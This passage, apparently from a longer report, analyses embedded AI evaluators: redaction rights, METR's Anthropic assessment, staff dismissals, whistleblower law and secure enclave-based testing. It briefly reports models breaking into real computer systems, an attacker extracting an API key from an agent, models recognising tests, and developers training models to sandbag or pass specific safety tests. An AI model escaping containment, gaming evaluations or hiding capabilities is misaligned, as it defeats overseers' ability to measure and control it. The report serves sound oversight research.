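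Frequent rotation also wastes time. If an evaluator needs a month to find the right records and people, a four-month pilot leaves three months of useful work, and a six-week pilot leaves about two weeks. In pilots this short, evaluators knowing too little about the company is probably a bigger danger than capture. The employee who told Beim about seeing capture after three weeks had joined an institution with long-standing habits of deference, which the evaluators at OpenAI have not had time to form. Capture will become a greater concern if the companies keep their promises and embedding becomes permanent. Terms of two or three years, with half of the team leaving at a time, would keep some knowledge of the company in place while bringing in people who are not yet used to its habits.

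Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' co-workers outside the company review the findings. These reviewers need to see the evidence, or they can check only whether the argument sounds sensible. But sharing the evidence with them conflicts with good security practice. Apollo Research, for instance, limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical. A developer could clear one or two reviewers at each evaluator to read everything. They would work outside the company and have no contact with the developer's staff. The New York Fed's experience suggests that these reviewers should be free to make a finding harsher as well as milder, and that the evaluator should record any change managers make to a conclusion.

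Apollo warns in its principles for embedded evaluations that even frank evaluators may have too little influence to matter. When the NRC cites a nuclear plant for a violation, the operator normally has to reply in writing and say what it will do. A developer could promise the same for each serious finding, with a deadline and a copy to its board. Without such a promise, a company could receive frank reports for years without acting on them.

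Such private promises would still last only as long as the company wanted. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December 2026 how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent. The most useful proposal it could make would be to stop companies from ending an evaluation unilaterally.

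## Who decides what is published

An evaluator who works inside a developer learns things that the developer would never publish, so access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. Without one, the developer would show the evaluator much less, because anything it showed might become public. The agreement also determines how much of what the evaluator finds can be shared with anyone else.

Some of this secrecy protects the public, because details of a safeguard help people defeat it. Some protects the company's business, and Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples. A third reason for secrecy is that if a developer explains how it got faster, its rivals may get faster too, which would worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But a developer could cite any of these reasons to hide an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell what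 was removed.

### Vetoes, edits, delays and redactions

A veto lets the developer stop a report from being published. Anthropic had a veto over METR's lightweight review of its misalignment section but didn't use it. Vetoes are hard to monitor because outsiders won't know a blocked report exists unless the evaluator is allowed to say that it wrote one.

METR (2026) describes a milder arrangement in its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in the model's system card. METR could have refused to sign off, so Anthropic could not attribute statements to METR without its agreement. But readers see only the agreed version and don't know which sentences Anthropic changed.

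If a developer has a right to redact, the evaluator can still publish its conclusion, but not all of the evidence for it. This is much better than a veto if readers already trust the evaluator, but a conclusion with no visible support may be worth very little to readers who don't.

A delay only postpones publication. Security researchers have long accepted short delays so that companies can fix flaws before criminals learn of them. The EU's code of practice asks signatories not to delay publication of outside evaluators' findings about released models for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

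Evaluators can also negotiate the right to disclose that the developer has removed something and whether any finding depended on it. METR had this right in two cases. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the four participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR had to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Without these statements, readers might have trusted both reports equally. However, the May statement did not cover the unflattering remarks that METR itself left out.

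### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access for its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". That covered nearly everything METR learned, since it needed special access in order to see non-public information. Anthropic's October terms for embedded evaluators limit redactions to certain categories, but this assessment had begun in August.

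METR put about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff on the project and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each stage, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

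Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the data, most of which fitted about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to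 benchmarks than its rivals', as explanations for the gap.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal polls on the company's Slack, their average estimate was that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

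### What Anthropic removed

According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, Brinsa notes, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

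METR could at least tell readers where the gaps were by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The redactions weakened the main estimate less than one might expect. Readers who study only the benchmark scores get a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on their assumptions. Even after seeing the private evidence, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also let METR use scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that without them, someone could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

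Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on whether the acceleration can continue, which is probably the most important question for the next year.

Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, because a list of what does and doesn't hold back a leading developer would be very useful to a competitor. The redactions also don't look like an attempt to make Anthropic seem safer. The company left an alarming conclusion unredacted, and Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the private case for it was stronger than the public one. But readers who think METR exaggerated or was too cautious cannot check whether they are right.

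### The August risk report

In its second November report, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August about the same subject. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR could compare this statement with the private version of the report.

According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, so it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

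Anthropic's public statement may well have been true. By METR's own central estimates for October, AI had raised the rate of progress from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. This comparison is rough, because a company's research could speed up without its models improving at the same rate. METR objects to what the wording left out. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3, and would not guess that the company considered more than 2 plausible.

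The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration, and METR thought the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the one meant as an early warning. Cotra went further in November, writing that, from her own reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's reports may have hastened this decision, but Anthropic did not say so.

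A company that writes its own risk report can leave things out from the start, so it doesn't need a right to redact. METR (2026) encountered this problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR thought the evidence was inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had first written.

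METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, although it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. An evaluator's right to disclose redactions is therefore incomplete unless it also covers omissions from the company's own reports. METR's comparison of the public and private August reports is a good model for covering omissions.

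### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo Research has a narrower agreement with OpenAI on redactions. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

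The ban on redacting something because it looks bad is sensible but hard to enforce. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so OpenAI would usually have a legitimate reason to remove an awkward passage. An evaluator could test the company's good faith by checking whether it left in flattering details that were equally confidential.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

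For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could write only that the company had not confirmed a statement relevant to monitoring.

Such a rule makes sense because engineers misremember things or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. But the rule fails when nobody wrote the problem down, which is when interviews are most useful. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who mentioned the problem, especially when OpenAI knows which employees it has approved to speak to Apollo. Apollo could reduce this danger by asking general questions, such as whether the monitoring ran without interruption all autumn, and by including some questions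 whose answers it already knows.

Readers will also find a refusal hard to interpret. For example, if 80% of employees' statements are accurate, and OpenAI confirms 90% of those and no false ones, only about 29% of the statements it declines to confirm are accurate. If it confirms only half of the accurate ones, the figure rises to 67%. A refusal could therefore mean that the employee was probably wrong or probably right. Apollo should publish how many confirmations it asked for and how many it got, to give readers at least some idea of how to interpret a refusal.

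METR's report on Anthropic suggests what readers could lose under such a rule. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, while another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. The second remark conflicts with METR's estimate of AI's share. Readers benefit from knowing that someone inside the company saw it differently, but a company could hardly confirm a personal opinion of this sort.

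Apollo has already had to use its right to discuss its working conditions. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

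It's too early to say who is right. OpenAI's November announcement promised access to "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, so if Meinke's description is accurate, the scope would be narrower than advertised. The public heard about the disagreement less than three weeks into a four-month project. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, Apollo might have had to finish a thin report and let readers assume it had seen everything it wanted.

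### Private evidence, public conclusions

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for when an evaluator uses private evidence to answer a question and gives the public only the answer. He doesn't mean the term as an insult and says he will probably replace it. The alternative is to assess a developer using only facts that the audience already knows or is allowed to know.

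His test is whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. By this test, METR did not launder the benchmark score that rose 1.9 times as fast, because readers can decide for themselves what the figure means, though they have to trust that METR isn't lying about it. METR's conclusion about bottlenecks is laundered, because it depends on an analysis that readers can't see. A single report can therefore contain both kinds of evidence, and readers should give them different weight.

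An evaluator that tests for dangerous capabilities may also keep its questions secret from the developer, so that nobody can train a model on the answers. This protects the test, but it limits what readers can check in much the same way as a developer's secrecy does.

In her September essay on transparent evidence, Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. In a mature field, an auditor can say that a company passed, and everyone knows roughly what this means. When methods aren't settled, readers learn mostly what the evaluator thinks from a bare verdict. Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

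Open evidence would also help developers learn from each other. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods privately with competitors, so their researchers rely on what rivals publish, which often lacks the detail needed to copy a method. Scientists outside the industry could also join the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than the companies' employees from moving quickly, so Cotra expects them to favour different trade-offs between safety and speed.

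Cotra wants rivals to learn from published evidence, but Anthropic redacted evidence to prevent this. They can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different information. If Anthropic finds a better way to catch models that cheat in training, the public gains when every other developer copies it, but if it finds a way to train models in half the time, anyone worried about the pace of AI should hope that the method stays secret.

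Some evidence is of both kinds. An evaluator can't fully explain why research is accelerating without revealing something about how to accelerate it. Even so, the developer could often release part of this evidence. METR could give a ratio without the underlying figures, or say that it had examined four possible bottlenecks and describe how strong the evidence was for each.

Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, when it would be less useful to competitors, but it would also be less useful to everyone else. METR estimates that a year of progress now equals about two years at the earlier pace, so evidence released after twelve months would describe a company that had since advanced considerably. A delay of three or four months would be more useful to the public but a much bigger concession by Anthropic.

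When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a few scientists from outside METR could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and say whether they would have reached the same conclusions. Readers would still have to trust experts, but they would no longer depend on one organisation whose staff have social ties to the company. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress demand the full report.

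The case for secrecy is strongest for information that could enable misuse, since people can know that a safeguard failed without knowing how to defeat it. The case is weaker for trade secrets. A company may be entitled to keep them, but its commercial interest gives the public no reason to feel reassured. A developer that withholds the evidence for a safety claim should expect people to believe the claim less.

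### How to score a developer that refuses access

Organisations that publish ratings of AI developers have to decide how to rate a company that tells them nothing. Buck notes that if the assessor makes its best guess, a company with surprisingly bad practices does better by staying silent, but if the assessor assumes the worst, the score is no longer an honest estimate and the company can dismiss it as uninformed.

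AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers on safety, marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said that this made the ratings less credible. They probably knew about security measures that Google hadn't disclosed, so they saw the low score as wrong.

An assessor who gives a best-guess score to developers that refuse access can still penalize refusal by considering which developers would refuse. Suppose five developers have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and the assessor knows these scores but not which developer has which. If all five refuse access, each gets the average, 50. The two best developers then gain by granting access. The remaining three average 30, so the one with a true score of 50 grants access too. The last two average 20, so the one with a true score of 30 also grants access. The assessor can then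 infer that the only developer still refusing has a score of 10.

This no longer holds if giving access does companies too much harm. Suppose each company that gives access loses the equivalent of 15 points, perhaps through leaked secrets and lost time. The three best companies still gain by opening up, but the company that deserves 30 would end up with only 15, so it prefers to stay silent and take the average of 20. The worst company then also gets 20, twice what it deserves. Anything that reduces the burden or risk of access for developers therefore makes silence more suspicious.

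Assessors can avoid much of the dilemma by judging separately how risky they think the developer is and how well the evidence supports that view. METR did this in its review of Anthropic's February report, when it agreed that the risk was very low but said that the report had not shown it. A developer that discloses nothing could likewise get an honest guess about its risk and a zero for evidence. Google's staff could hardly object to a zero for disclosure, whatever they knew about the company's security.

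Ratings that compare companies create another difficulty. Buck points out that a developer has more to lose from sharing private information if readers can use it to rank the developer against its rivals. He says METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four companies in its May report, partly by not attributing some information to particular companies. This probably helped METR get all four to take part. But readers could learn about the industry's weaknesses without always knowing which company had them, and a company is under little pressure to improve if nobody can identify it.

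### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

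The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something, or used a channel, that OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI may also have applied those rules more strictly because it disliked what METR was hearing. Outsiders can't decide between these possibilities without knowing which rule the researchers broke and whether the company normally dismisses people for breaking it. OpenAI could explain the rule without revealing the information.

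Other employees must decide what to do without knowing either, and the effect on them could be large. Suppose five people at a developer know about a safety problem, and each has a 40% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has a 92% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 41%. If the company has also approved only one of the five to talk to evaluators, the evaluator's chance falls to 10%. Nobody has measured such an effect at OpenAI, but the company gave its staff a reason for caution five weeks before it announced its embedded evaluators.

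The simplest remedy is a written rule that sharing information with an embedded evaluator who is cleared to have it is not a leak. Anthropic already encourages its staff to speak freely to METR. A promise not to discipline anyone for doing so would be stronger, because an employee could rely on it in a dispute.

### Protection from retaliation

Existing laws mainly protect employees who go to the authorities. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The law doesn't mention private evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR could not count on this protection,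 even if METR was working in the company's offices.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances they protect people who go public, for example after the authorities fail to act. But not every safety problem breaches the Act, and much of what an evaluator wants to hear about is legal.

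The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators for testing released models and publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. A company could keep both promises and still decline to invite an evaluator back.

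In a June 2024 letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, which could be an evaluator such as METR. The letter followed reports that OpenAI had threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from those agreements.

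US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators, to Congress or within their company. People punished for reporting could seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay. Adding accredited evaluators to the list of those who can receive these reports would be a small change to the text, and it would protect the conversations that embedded evaluation depends on.

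None of these measures protects an evaluator's future access. If a developer must publicly explain why an agreement ended, the evaluator should be able to publish a reply alongside the explanation, so that the next evaluator can judge why it ended.

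## Technical ways to give access without giving away secrets

Security is the most respectable reason for refusing deep access, because a developer can't take back a stolen model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can strip out the safeguards and run the model wherever they like. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a field in which developers restrict access because of security worries and evaluators go without the information they need. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project.

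### What could leak

Weights are the most valuable thing to steal, but a rival could also gain a lot from learning how a developer builds its models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned the latest algorithms could therefore save a large part of its computing costs.

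Shallow access carries some risk too. Someone who can send a model enough questions can train an imitation of it on the answers. Researchers have also used the probabilities behind a commercial model's answers to work out part of its internal structure. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter a model to be the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder with an evaluator's password could plant a backdoor that affects every later user.

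The case closest to what developers fear happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues describe other incidents, but most did not involve evaluators, and their risk ratings rely partly on expert opinion. Their work is a useful list of what might go wrong, but it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

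Even careful evaluators add risk if each holds a copy of a secret. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing the secret in a given year. If it gives copies to four evaluators that are just as secure, the chance that at least one of the five loses it is almost 10%. Small non-profits are probably less secure than a large AI company, so the real increase could be bigger. The obvious way to limit this risk is to let evaluators use the secret without holding a copy.

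### How METR keeps secrets, and two near-misses

Between March and June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). This makes it an attractive target, because a thief who broke in might reach material from four developers at once.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries visible outside a meeting room, bets on prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a particular model.

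These rules limit what some of the best-informed people in the field can contribute to public debate. METR asks its staff not to use private knowledge when commenting on developers. It also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks outside official statements, such as saying that every developer is still far from managing a certain task.

In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model time.

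METR was slow to notice the theft because its own evaluations are so large that strange spikes and error messages looked normal. It also got its tokens free, so there was no bill to alert anyone and no spending limit to stop the thief. Free tokens raise questions about an evaluator's independence, and in this case they also weakened its security.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The hackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR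 found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, although they could have accessed some sensitive model output in the second. An outside security firm confirmed METR's findings about the stolen key. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of keys. It showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes, but the account is still believable because it is embarrassing to METR. The incidents support the developers' worry that evaluators are targets. However, the failures were ordinary, and a bigger security budget can reduce them. METR's list of the sensitive material it handles also does not mention any developer's model weights.

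Evaluators can also fail to contain a model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. It attributes them to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment that let the models reach the internet.

### Running tests on a model that nobody hands over

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store or send it. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Confidential computing prevents this with an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

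Enclaves also offer attestation. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the chip. Changing even one line of the software changes the fingerprint, so someone can check remotely which program is running.

A paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, combines this hardware with two further layers. A fixed interface gives the evaluator selected signals from inside the model, and a filter limits what can leave. An evaluation could work like this:

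1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave, and each records its fingerprint.
2. The enclave starts, and both sides check the signed fingerprint against their records.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends its tests. Each releases its decryption key only to an enclave with the right fingerprint.
4. The model takes the tests. The evaluator's code can request signals through the interface, such as the activations at a certain layer, but the interface has no command for reading the weights.
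5. The filter inspects everything on its way out and blocks whatever exceeds the agreed limits.
6. The evaluator receives the results, with a signed record of the software that produced them.

The filter matters because a model's internal signals, called activations, can reveal a lot about it. Suppose each layer of a model produces 8,000 numbers for every word fragment, at two bytes each. One layer's activations over a million fragments would take up 16 gigabytes, and could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model lied in 300 test runs can train a lie-detecting probe inside the enclave and take out only 300 scores, or about a kilobyte. The filter can let the scores through and block the raw activations with little loss to the evaluator.

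A tight filter on what evaluators can see works well when they already know what to look for. Evaluators who are exploring want to see the raw signals, because the interesting pattern may be one that nobody thought to write a probe for. The filter therefore protects the developer but limits the most open-ended research. The two sides could partly solve this by agreeing that evaluators can browse raw signals on a screen at the developer's site but export only summaries.

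### What people have built so far

The ICML paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface for reading a model's internals as a concrete design that someone still has to build and test. Three projects have tried out parts of the idea.

| Project | Model | What the evaluators studied | Real secrets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model | Answers to public biology questions | None |
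| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, an open-weight model | Activations | None in the model |
| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model | Answers to secret prompts | The weights and the prompts |

The Google pilot is the most important of these because both sides had secrets to protect. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software that coordinated the tests, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the model's responses either.

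But these evaluators saw only the model's answers, so the pilot gave them no deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and its weights are presumably worth much less to a thief than those of its best model. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on a Google product to keep their secrets from Google. Attestation is meant to make that safe, but it works only if the evaluators, or somebody they trust, can check what the fingerprint stands for.

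Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested the other half of the idea by working with Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing, to read a model's activations inside an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the result from Tinfoil's side. The model had about 744 billion parameters, so size is no longer a serious obstacle. Anyone can download its weights, so the test showed that the method runs but not that it would withstand a determined thief.

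Protection made these runs about a third slower. The slowdown is much smaller for ordinary use of a model, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a small model and almost nothing for a larger one. These runs slow down more because the tool that reads activations makes the main processor issue instructions to the graphics chip one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. Most of the delay comes from the tool itself. In one set of McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, a normal unprotected run took 0.45 seconds. The tool raised this to 1.57 seconds, and protection raised it to 2.17. An evaluator would therefore need almost five times the usual computing time with protection, and three and a half times without it. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost time.

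It's less clear how well enclaves would stand up to a government's hackers. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves indirectly, for example by measuring how long operations take. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing can't secure a whole system on its own. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away and warned that they might need new chips. Google's pilot came 14 months later and used existing hardware, but it didn't establish whether that hardware can resist a serious attack.

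Developers have their own reasons to solve this problem. Anthropic, for example, is researching the same technology to protect its weights and its customers' data. If developers start running their best models in enclaves for these reasons, adding an evaluator's interface will be much cheaper, and it will be much harder to argue that enclaves are too immature for evaluations.

### Hiding the test from the developer

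Most proposals for secure access protect only the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that evaluators have secrets too. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

Evaluators mostly want to hide their test questions and scoring methods, because some questions, such as those about weapons, are dangerous in themselves, and others stop being useful once the developer has seen them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to do badly on particular tests of dangerous abilities, or to behave safely only on particular safety tests.

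Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. The cars' software recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and runs the model on its own servers.

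Suppose an evaluator has written 400 secret requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model gives dangerous help with 20% of all such requests. It will fail on about 80 of the 400. If the evaluator sends the requests through the developer's servers, the developer could record them and train the next version to refuse those 400. The new version would pass the test and still help with 20% of the requests that the test left out.

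The evaluator could protect itself by using 100 new requests each time, but the set would last for only four evaluations, and each result would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points instead of 4. In an enclave, the developer never sees the requests, so the evaluator can use all 400 every time. The developer learns that its model failed about 80 of them but not which ones. To improve the score, it has to make the model safer on requests of this kind in general.

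Secrecy of this sort stops the developer from studying the test, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. An evaluator needs some way to detect or suppress that recognition, which is one reason Apollo Research (2026) wants white-box access. An enclave that returns only answers would keep the test secret from the developer but wouldn't help the evaluator with this problem.

Without an enclave, evaluators rely on developers' promises to protect their privacy. Some developers offer "zero data retention", meaning they don't keep a customer's prompts, but *Ensuring mutual privacy* doubts that an evaluator could verify this. Embedding evaluators in the company is probably worse for their privacy. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's equipment, which keeps Anthropic's secrets inside the company but could let Anthropic watch almost everything they do.

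One reasonable argument for letting the developer watch is that it could help evaluators find more problems. After reading ARC's report on one of its early models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. The paper argues that evaluators could get most of this benefit from more information about the model, even if they sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows. After the evaluation, they could also show the developer a sample of failed requests, so that it has specific failures to fix, and remove those requests from the test.

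Developers also legitimately need to know that an evaluator with an unsafeguarded model isn't misusing it. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave, so that a developer can do safety monitoring within limits that others can verify. If a developer applied this method to evaluators, attestation would show both sides exactly what the monitor was checking for, and the developer could learn of rule violations without reading the evaluator's tests. The monitor could make mistakes or be tricked, so this would suit some evaluations better than others. A trusted human intermediary could do the monitoring instead, if developers were willing to hand over control of it.

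### What RUSI recommends

Hurel and colleagues, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, recommend that developers and evaluators agree on a common vocabulary for access, adopt shared security practices, and pool what they learn from incidents. Their suggested controls include enclaves for access to weights, environments that block data export, and passwords that expire automatically. Evaluators would undergo a security check before getting access, promise to report breaches, and destroy data afterwards.

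Some of these measures would have helped METR. If the stolen key had expired after a week, and the thief had used it at a steady rate, the loss would have been about $200,000 instead of $600,000. The key would also have stopped working even if nobody had noticed the theft.

Other controls conflict with mutual privacy. RUSI's list includes logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, and having developers review the pattern of evaluators' queries. Both can reveal that someone is slowly copying the model, but they can also reveal the test to the developer. Evaluators should accept such monitoring only if it runs inside an enclave or someone other than the developer does it.

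The common vocabulary is also used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but change what the levels contain. The original AL1 gives evaluators the model's chain of thought, while the RUSI version moves the raw chain of thought to AL2 and reduces AL1 to little more than prompts, answers and basic documents. A developer could therefore offer "AL1 access" and mean much less than the evaluator expects. Contracts should list the actual permissions until everyone uses the labels in the same way.

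### What the hardware can't guarantee

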